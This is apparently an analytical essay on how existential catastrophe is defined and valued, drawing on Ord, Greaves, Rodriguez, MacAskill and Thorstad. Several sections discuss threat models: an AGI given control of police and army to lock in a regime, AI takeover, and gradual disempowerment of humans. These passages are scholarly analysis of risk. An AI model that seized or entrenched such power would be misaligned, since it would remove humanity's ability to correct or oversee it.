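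Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid both difficulties by using objective probabilities. The chance that a regime will last can be close to 100% even if nobody has any evidence of it, so expected value falls when the regime takes over and doesn't fall again when people discover that it will last. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the objective chance of whatever happens was always 100%, so nothing can ever lower expected value.

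In defence of using chances, Greaves replies that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. In the same sense, President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But it is hard to decide which science's chances to use, since biology, psychology and political science might each give different ones. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, but thinks people who are more troubled by known catastrophes could reasonably choose chances.

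### How much has to go?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't say how large a "large fraction" is. An essay from Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's later explanation in *The Precipice*, which leaves the threshold vague but requires that "very little remains". The essay suggests adding "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to the definition. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses the term for "a near-total loss of value". Each event in the table below starts from the same expected value of 60.

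| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Catastrophe if α = 50%? | If α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 2.6 | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship with a 20% chance of escape | 13.6 | 77% | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship with a 50% chance of escape | 31 | 48% | No | No |
| New weapon cuts the chance of a good future from 60% to 25% | 25 | 58% | Yes | No |

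The new weapon is the awkward case because, at the lower threshold, its invention counts as an existential catastrophe even if it is never used, nobody dies and the future goes well. That blurs the line between a catastrophe and the risk of one, which writers already find hard to keep. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives each pandemic a small chance of "causing an existential risk", presumably meaning an existential catastrophe.

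A gradual decline creates the opposite problem. If each of 22 bad decisions removes a tenth of the remaining expected value, about 90% of the original expected value is gone by the end, but no single decision comes close to either threshold. Convergence Analysis wants the term to cover slow losses like this, and losses that nobody notices. Ord compares them to parents' decision not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's life. The obvious answer is to treat the whole decline as one event, but if people can group decisions however they like, they can turn almost any run of bad luck into an existential catastrophe by making the run long enough.

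A very small loss can also be an existential catastrophe if little is left to lose. Suppose life under the dictatorship is worth nothing, so all humanity has left is the 1% chance of escape, worth 0.6. Closing the way out destroys all the remaining value and is therefore an existential catastrophe. A war that lowered the original expected value from 60 to 40 would destroy 33 times as much value but would not be an existential catastrophe. The fraction lost measures how bad an event is for people in that situation, not how much value it destroys.

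Tiny chances of a vast future also cause problems for measuring potential by expected value. Suppose humanity is sure to have a million good years on Earth and has a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way. On the total view, with Greaves and MacAskill's population figures, the chance of settlement accounts for nearly all the expected value. A treaty that permanently banned space settlement would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though there was a 99.99% chance that humanity would never have settled the galaxy anyway. Anyone who distrusts expected value when probabilities are tiny will also distrust this conclusion.

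*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions the need for a high threshold. It proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", where decisions can change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, or 0.06 in the example. This category does not set existential catastrophes apart as a special class, at least for deciding what to work on.

### Enormous suffering that ends

An event can be as bad as extinction and still leave the long-term future unchanged. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. These people have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything goes on as it would have otherwise. If the suffering has a value of −60 and the future has a value of 60, the total loss is the same as if humanity had gone extinct.

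By the inequality, this is an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather exclude it, because the dangers people actually worry about would lower wellbeing across the whole future, not in one terrible spike. Her preferred definition therefore requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. Since this definition doesn't depend only on how bad an event is, it may include one event and exclude another that is equally bad.

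Adding "permanent" may also bring back the puzzle that Cotton-Barratt and Ord started with. If it means that humanity never recovers, then a takeover that people eventually escape was not an existential catastrophe. The definition avoids this result only if a loss counts as permanent when it is expected to last. When the takeover happens, it lowers the wellbeing that people can expect at every later date, and an unlikely escape afterwards doesn't change that.

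### Existential hope

If humanity does escape, expected value jumps from 2.6 back to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this an existential **eucatastrophe**, meaning one after which expected value is much higher. They take the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The chance of a eucatastrophe is **existential hope**, just as the chance of a catastrophe is existential risk.

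They think the origin of life was probably one. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence were perhaps others, if they were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and suggests that future examples might include space settlement or advanced AI that is friendly to humans. In the forum post *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt gives more modest goals, such as governments that plan for the long term or a society where it is normal to care about avoiding suffering.

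Pursuing existential hope may not differ from reducing existential risk. Greaves tests this with a simple model in which the future's value depends on whether one thing happens. Suppose the future is worth 100 if it happens and 2 if it doesn't, and the chances are even. The expected value is then 51. Success would raise it by 49, which is a eucatastrophe, and failure would lower it by 49, which is a catastrophe. Anything that makes success more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

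If an existential catastrophe is the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, whether an event counts as one depends on how likely it already was. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure is worth 2. If success has a 99% chance, the expected value is about 99, so failure would be a catastrophe, while success would add little. If success has a 1% chance, the expected value is about 3, so success would multiply it more than thirtyfold, while failure would remove only about a third. On this definition, a civilisation that was almost sure to end up under a permanent dictatorship would suffer no existential catastrophe when the dictatorship arrived.

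The two ideas can also differ because failing to do something, such as settle another planet, may not be an event in the ordinary sense. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that Bostrom's definition, which compares us with the best we could achieve, makes every missed eucatastrophe a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about events. If life never begins on a planet where it might have, it is strange to say that the planet is undergoing a catastrophe billions of years long.

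Their practical example is less convincing. They say people who try to avert particular threats are reducing risk, while people who prepare the world for whatever may come are increasing hope. But as Greaves objects, if what may come is more danger, preparing for it is just another way to reduce risk.

The name "existential hope" was a compromise. Cotton-Barratt explained in the discussion of the post that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, and that most readers would see "catastrophe" inside "eucatastrophe" and assume it was bad. One commenter thought "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of existential despair. The name has still caught on to some extent. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, runs an initiative called Existential Hope, and S. J. Beard used the phrase as a book title.

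### Do the words bias the thinking?

The expected-value definition lets people disagree about what is valuable, but the term "existential catastrophe" may still bias their answers. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Arepo (2022) objects that such a catastrophe need not threaten anyone's existence or look like a catastrophe to anybody alive. If everyone came to believe that a larger population is not in itself better, and humanity therefore stayed on Earth, the spread of this belief would be an existential catastrophe under the usual terminology. Arepo favours views like the total view, but doesn't think a definition should decide whether they are right.

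This objection is stronger against how people use the term than against the definition itself. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about, so someone who sees nothing wrong with a small, happy population can accept their definition and still deny that humanity would lose anything by staying on Earth. The bias arises when writers assume the total view and then present their list of existential catastrophes as if it followed from the meaning of the term.

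Arepo also objects to sorting disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Nearly every setback, perhaps even one as minor as the 2008 financial crisis, adds some chance of early extinction, and nearly all leave some chance of recovery. Arepo thinks disasters differ mainly in degree, like mountains and hills, rather than in kind, and that researchers should therefore estimate how much each one would reduce expected value.

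Under the expected-value definition, once someone has estimated that a disaster would destroy 48% or 52% of expected value, which side of a 50% line it falls on makes no difference to any decision. Greaves accepts that the line is arbitrary and says this is appropriate because the concept is vague in the same way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), by contrast, treats existential catastrophe as several distinct outcomes that need not be comparable on a single scale: the death of every human, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over events. It recommends that researchers specify which they mean. This helps anyone working out how a danger might unfold, since a virus and a slow transfer of power to machines need different explanations. But someone who can prevent only one of these outcomes still has to compare how bad they are.

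Some people also object to the word "humanity". Ord uses it because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and he counts what we do for other animals as part of our potential. One commenter on Arepo's post doubted that readers would remember this, and compared "humanity" to "mankind", which people gave up because it seemed to leave out women. Another pointed out that "humanity's potential" sounds like the good that humans could experience, when Ord means the good they could bring about.

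Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* considers a longer definition that mentions humanity's "descendants" and their power to cause morally valuable outcomes, but concludes that it might sound weirder and move people less. For the most common case, where someone is talking only about extinction, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the simpler term "extinction risk", which people already understand.

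## When is a loss permanent?

If the survivors of a nuclear war had not rebuilt industry after a thousand years, they might still do so in the next thousand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain why humanity would never recover, and that a long disruption alone doesn't show this. The same is true of a dictatorship, or of any other loss that leaves people alive. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so the case for calling any of these losses existential depends on how good the explanation is.

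### Would survivors rebuild?

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, present Rodriguez's finding that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and European civilisation carried on. But no disaster has destroyed industrial society everywhere at once, so past population crashes are only a loose guide.

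*How long until recovery after collapse?* notes that recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level counts as recovered. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, later posted on the EA Forum, Rodriguez considers a severe case in which the survivors' descendants have lost both farming and industry. Farming began independently in several places, each time soon after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly wherever the climate allows. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. She estimates that a farming society takes about 10,000 years on average to industrialise if Britain's timing was roughly typical, and about 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

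Rodriguez then divides these times by 3 to 90, because survivors would inherit so much. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Some 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. But having an example to copy isn't always enough. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez thinks modern libraries would prevent such losses, but the Roman architect Vitruvius had described the material in a book that also survived.

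Depleted fuels and ores look like a smaller obstacle. A single open-cast mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850, and survivors could reach that coal without advanced technology. They could also burn charcoal and melt down scrap metal. Most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is gone, but they could extract sulphur from fool's gold, a common mineral, using more difficult chemistry.

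The biggest factor in Rodriguez's estimate is a fivefold to tenfold speed-up from surviving institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the other factors multiply to a speed-up of about 0.5 to 9 times, so rebuilding might take longer than it did the first time.

To turn recovery times into odds, she estimates the chance that recovery comes before extinction from natural causes. Her figures fit the formula E/(E + R), where R is the average number of years until recovery and E is the average number until natural extinction. The table applies this formula to three yearly rates of natural extinction, all upper limits that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from how long humans and their ancestors have survived.

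| Average time to rebuild | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 74% | 32% |
| 165,000 years | 84% | 35% | 8% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 22% | 4.5% |

The first two rows use Rodriguez's two averages with a threefold speed-up. The third uses her pessimistic average, leaves out the factor for institutions and sets every other factor to its lowest value. In the last row, recovery takes as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

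These odds leave out dangers that the catastrophe itself might create. Rodriguez calls the draft outdated and now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Even such stagnation might not be permanent, because at a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, people would have about a 71% chance of surviving 300,000 years.

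Bostrom also expects a collapsed civilisation to rebuild eventually, unless something specific prevents it. He suggests three possible obstacles: the loss of a critical resource, irreversible damage to the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase. The last would be the hardest to escape, because rebuilding would give such groups the means to do it again.

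### Collapse again and again

That weapon could produce a cycle of recovery and collapse. As Bostrom argues, the cycle is unlikely to go on indefinitely. But it could end in extinction or a collapse with no recovery, as well as in lasting recovery. Rodriguez thinks natural resources might support one recovery or a few, but is much less sure they could support many. If each cycle uses up more of the resources the next one needs, extinction or permanent collapse becomes more likely.

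Bostrom argues that if many cycles of similar size were normal, most people would live in the later ones, yet we live in the first. He takes this as a hint that civilisations usually die out or transform themselves instead of repeating the cycle.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models repeated collapse in ten imagined futures, each a thousand years long. A civilisation in the model uses up resources every year and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it starts again with a fixed share of its original resources. In the scenario "Living with the Land", the original resources last 240 years. Each recovery then takes 100 years and restores a tenth of them, enough for 24 more years. The civilisation is therefore active for only 384 of the thousand years, or about 38%, the lowest share in the study.

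Across the scenarios, the rate of depletion and the share of resources recovered mattered most. Blanco and colleagues chose the values for both by judgement rather than from data. The model also can't show whether a cycle would end, because every civilisation restarts with the same share of the original stock, as if the coal burnt in one round were back in the ground for the next.

### Regimes that nobody can remove

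A permanent dictatorship would have to survive everything that has ended dictatorships so far. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from the top, after Stalin and Mao died and later leaders lost faith in the system. Caplan thinks richer and freer neighbours helped undermine that faith. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, and new technology could make its leaders live longer or help them choose loyal successors.

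Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if the number did not fall. But a regime that lasted a thousand years would waste only a millionth of a billion-year future, so it would have to last far longer to be an existential catastrophe.

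*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes technologies that might make a dictatorship permanent. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers able to design their citizens could create sincere supporters, and would then not need surveillance. They might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their political beliefs. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might still choose to give up power, but thinks a dictator would be more likely to entrench it.

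### AI as the enforcer

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would let institutions pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

MacAskill describes a method in which a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives it control of the police and the army. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the constitution meant.

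Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be feasible, not that it will happen. Developers would first have to learn how to give an AGI the goals they intended, and most of the world's economic and military powers would have to back the institution or leave it strong enough to defend itself. Even then, Finnveden and colleagues expect the institution to last only "with high probability".

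Backups preserve the goals of an AGI that enforces a constitution, but if the AGI keeps learning, it may act differently on the same goals. New facts can also change what the constitution's words mean. If the constitution guarantees freedom to every person, the AGI will eventually have to decide whether some new kind of digital mind is a person. Reloading the original AGI doesn't settle this, since it would have to learn the same facts before it could decide. The society could become something its founders would have hated even if the constitution's wording never changed.

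A regime could also end by chance. Its enforcer might make mistakes, or behave randomly on purpose so that opponents couldn't predict it. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its average yearly risk of ending must be no more than about one in 1.4 billion. Bostrom argues that stagnant societies, like cycles of collapse, would probably be disrupted by something over a long enough time.

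MacAskill answers that a government's risk of losing power can keep falling. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk stayed at 10% in each of these periods, the government would have only about a 6% chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to pass a billion years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk, and nobody has evidence about that beyond a few centuries.

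This makes the catastrophe hard to date. Most of humanity's expected value might be lost when the government secures its first ten years, long before anyone builds the AGI that makes its rule permanent. People at the time might think they are seeing an ordinary seizure of power.

### First claims in space

A loss can last even if no single regime controls everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to seize once technology is mature. An attacker would have to cross light years and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever first claims a star system might keep it indefinitely.

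The rule for dividing up the stars would then have lasting effects. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the contest could start within the solar system, where a country or company that took control of resources beyond Earth might gain a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

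Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, until someone invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill replies that a mature civilisation would have no major inventions left to make. But we can only guess whether defence would win at that point, because the answer depends on weapons that don't exist. Threatening to destroy resources deters only attackers who want to use them, not those who merely want the defender gone. And even if strong borders kept every invader out, the people inside could still change their minds.

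A bad division of space fits the definition of existential catastrophe only if it wastes most of the future. If ten groups took equal shares and one left its share empty, humanity would permanently lose about a tenth of its potential. That would be an astronomical number of lives, but too small a fraction of the future to meet the definition.

### Loss without a decisive moment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a permanent loss that could happen without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments can prosper without most people and have less reason to serve them. Each step may look sensible because anyone who refuses it falls behind competitors. By the time people want to reverse the process, they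 may have no bargaining power left.

People who gradually lost their influence might never regain it, but this assumes that they wouldn't respond while they still had some. They would have plenty of warning if their wages and political power shrank over decades. However, a country that slowed down alone might lose out to one that didn't.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down a society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. David Manheim raises a similar worry, not specific to AI, in a paper on systemic existential risk. He argues that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and suggests that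 this fragility may be inevitable.

Accumulative risk adds to the difficulty that slow declines pose for a definition based on events. Suppose expected value falls from 60 to 5 as resilience wears away, in steps too small for any one to count as an existential catastrophe, and a financial crisis then brings it to 0. The crisis counts as an existential catastrophe because it destroys everything that remains, although more than nine-tenths of the loss came earlier. Someone trying to prevent such catastrophes might study financial crises when the loss of resilience was the better target.

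Lock-in is easier to apply here because it describes a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, however it got there. But the term is also vague. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen significantly, and MacAskill notes that there is no clear threshold for how large a fall is significant.

### Does everything else wash out?

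Some people doubt that anything short of extinction has a lasting effect, a view that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "persistence skepticism". Empires, religions and world wars have changed history, but on this view their effects fade until, a million years later, the world is much as it would have been without them.

Economists have found cases of both recovery and lasting harm. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, showed that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, returned to their earlier population trends within a few decades. But Melissa Dell (2010) found in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* that a system of forced labour abolished in 1812 still lowers household consumption by about a quarter in the districts that had to supply workers. Results like Dell's may be less secure than they look, because Morgan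 Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, reexamined 27 such studies and found that random geographical patterns often explained the modern data at least as well as the historical causes did. Even if Dell's result holds, an effect that has lasted two centuries is little evidence about whether a loss would last a million years.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. He doesn't rely on the historical record, in which change has continued because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, rivals compete and inventions upset the old order. Advanced technology could end all of these sources of change.

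He also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals didn't, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are one half, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If that civilisation were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth only a quarter of what it would be if nothing could replace us.

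A consistent sceptic also has to stop worrying about the long-run effects of an AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi point out that an AI which killed or disempowered everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, so the survival of civilisation would not be at stake. Anyone who still thinks a takeover would be terrible for the far future must believe that an event this century can have a lasting effect on how good civilisation is. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept this about AI but refuse to consider whether, say, American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. A sceptic could answer that human societies are much more like one another than like a civilisation of machines.

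MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread of possible outcomes. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates are judgements and were not calculated.

Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that anyone can predict the direction of these effects. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the far future, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. The founders did try to make their values last, and for 250 years they have largely succeeded. But nobody in 1787 could have known that their long-term influence might depend on which country built superintelligence first.

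## How much is reducing the risk worth?

Even people who doubt that most events have lasting effects usually make an exception for human extinction. That leaves the question of how much it is worth to make such a catastrophe slightly less likely. In 2013 Bostrom answered with a single multiplication. If the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives, then lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, saves on average

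10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

which is a hundred times a million. He then repeats the exercise with his estimate of 10^52 simulated lives, giving it only a 1% chance of being right. On that basis, he says, removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. (His inputs actually give 10^30.)

Bostrom suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than a guarantee of saving a billion people. He adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly also raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect would matter more than the lives themselves.

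The multiplication assumes that if humanity escapes a catastrophe now, it will survive for the whole billion years, but it probably won't if later centuries are just as dangerous.

### One century at a time

David Thorstad explores this possibility in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

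v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v, made up of v for this century and the 4v expected afterwards, so the cut gains 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk were 2% per century instead, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50v, so the gain would again be 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fr × v/r = fv, so even removing it completely gains only v, the value of one century.

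Bostrom assumes a billion people on Earth, so v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% a century, his reduction of 10^-8 is worth 5 × 10^9 × 10^-8, or 50 lives, instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad calls the belief that current risk is very high "existential risk pessimism". Perhaps surprisingly, pessimism does not strengthen the case for safety work in this model. It does not change the value of cutting risk by a given proportion, and it lowers the value of each percentage point of reduction, because a more dangerous future is shorter on average.

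The future might also become more valuable as populations grow or spread into space. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under four assumptions about growth.

| Value of each century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows with time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Grows with time squared | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Grows with time cubed | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

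Cubic growth, which would fit steady expansion through space, produces enormous values, but only if the risk is low. Exponential growth of just 25% a century (about 0.22% a year) would make the expected value of the future infinite, even at 20% risk a century. Like Ord, Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. At 2.1% a year, for example, average income would pass 10^100 dollars within 11,000 years.

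Safety work might also protect later centuries, for example by founding institutions that last. But if the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut in every future century's risk is worth only about 0.56v, while a 90% cut is worth 45v.

High constant risk has the same effect as discounting the future, in this case by about 0.22% a year. Thorstad points out that a critic of longtermism could therefore give future people full weight and still conclude that most of the value we can affect is in the near future.

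### If the danger passes

Many pessimists expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilisations enter when they acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some of them survive. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, r_l. The value of the future after the drop is S = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

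fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

Suppose there are two centuries at 20% and then 0.1% a century for ever. A 10% cut again adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next one and reaching a future worth 999v. That part of the gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or just under 16v, and the two dangerous centuries contribute another 0.036v. The total is about 16v, or 160 times as much as in the simple model. (The paper's text says 160 centuries, but its formula and table both give 16. A gain of 160v requires the later risk to be 0.01%.)

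This table gives the value of the same 10% cut for other cases.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

For reducing today's risk to be worth a great deal, the danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend to a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second is almost certain to die within the year even if they survive today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

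A short time of perils also means that pessimism about the present risk makes reducing it more valuable. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the present risk is 2% and 16v if it is 20%. The same percentage cut removes more risk when the present risk is higher, and a high present risk no longer implies a short future.

Even 16v is far below Bostrom's figures. For humanity to last another billion years on average, the later risk must be about one in ten million per century. The 10% cut would then be worth about 160,000v. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on the risk falling about two-million-fold and staying that low.

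### Why might the risk fall?

Pessimists think the risk is high mostly because of new technology. Thorstad observes that future technology will probably be more powerful than ours, which suggests that the risk will rise. He examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds none of them strong enough.

Sagan, Elon Musk and Ćirković have argued that humanity would be safer on many planets. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of the total risk he estimates. The larger dangers in his estimate come from engineered diseases and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be much of an obstacle to a machine able to take over the Earth. If people settle around other stars, the distances between them might eventually give years of warning, but that is thousands of years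 in the future.

Others, such as Ord, hope that humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad asks how much each virtue could reduce the risk. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect. That might make safety twenty times as important to them, which is much less than the pessimist needs. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. However, the fall in risk need not be proportional to the rise in concern. A modest rise in concern might be enough to win a treaty that removes most of a danger.

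The third reason is growing wealth, which is the basis of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Thorstad's main objection is that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most pessimists blame technology, but this applies only to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. Thorstad also doubts that money can always buy safety, because safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing such a system would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the 2020 model's result depends mainly on its assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

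Thorstad leaves out protective AI, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, because an AI that could enforce a constitution for millions of years, as Finnveden and colleagues think feasible, could presumably also enforce a ban on dangerous technologies. MacAskill's 2025 argument that a secure government can use its security to become more secure might also apply to a whole civilisation. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering one. But the same AI could keep a terrible regime in power, so this way out of the time of perils carries an existential risk of its own.

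Even a small chance that the risk will eventually fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will be 20% per century for two centuries and then fall to one in ten million, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% for ever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,600v, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't have the same effect, because a 10% cut is worth 0.1v at every level.

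*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues along these lines. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. A constant risk of 20% per century isn't a neutral starting point, because *Homo sapiens* has survived about 3,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible at that rate. Pessimists therefore already believe that the risk has changed enormously. But it's easy to invent claims that would have huge consequences if they were true, and they can't all deserve a 1% chance, so a claim as strong as a permanent two-million-fold fall in risk needs evidence of its own.

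### Errors in published estimates

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) looks for errors in the calculations themselves. He mostly leaves the time of perils aside, accepts the total view and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in each century. Reducing the risk over the whole future by 10^-8 can require a very large reduction in the risk per century. If the risk is the same in every century, even a 10^-8 chance of surviving a billion years requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. (The paper prints 1.6, but its equation gives 1.8.) *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another reply, gives a similar example, in which a risk of 0.001% per thousand years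 leaves about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

People today also can't do much about risks a million years from now. Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 others must run none to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

This criticism depends on the risk staying constant. Suppose instead that humanity already has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years, with a 20% risk this century and most of the remaining risk soon after. Reducing this century's risk by eight millionths of a percentage point would then raise that chance by 10^-8, so the change Bostrom describes would require only a small reduction in this century's risk.

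Another mistake is to estimate the value of reducing one risk while ignoring the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake. One of their three models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% a century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If he also assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. If the total risk is 1% a century instead of 20%, other dangers barely change the original estimate, but limiting the effect to this century still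 raises the cost to between $1,800 and $5,000.

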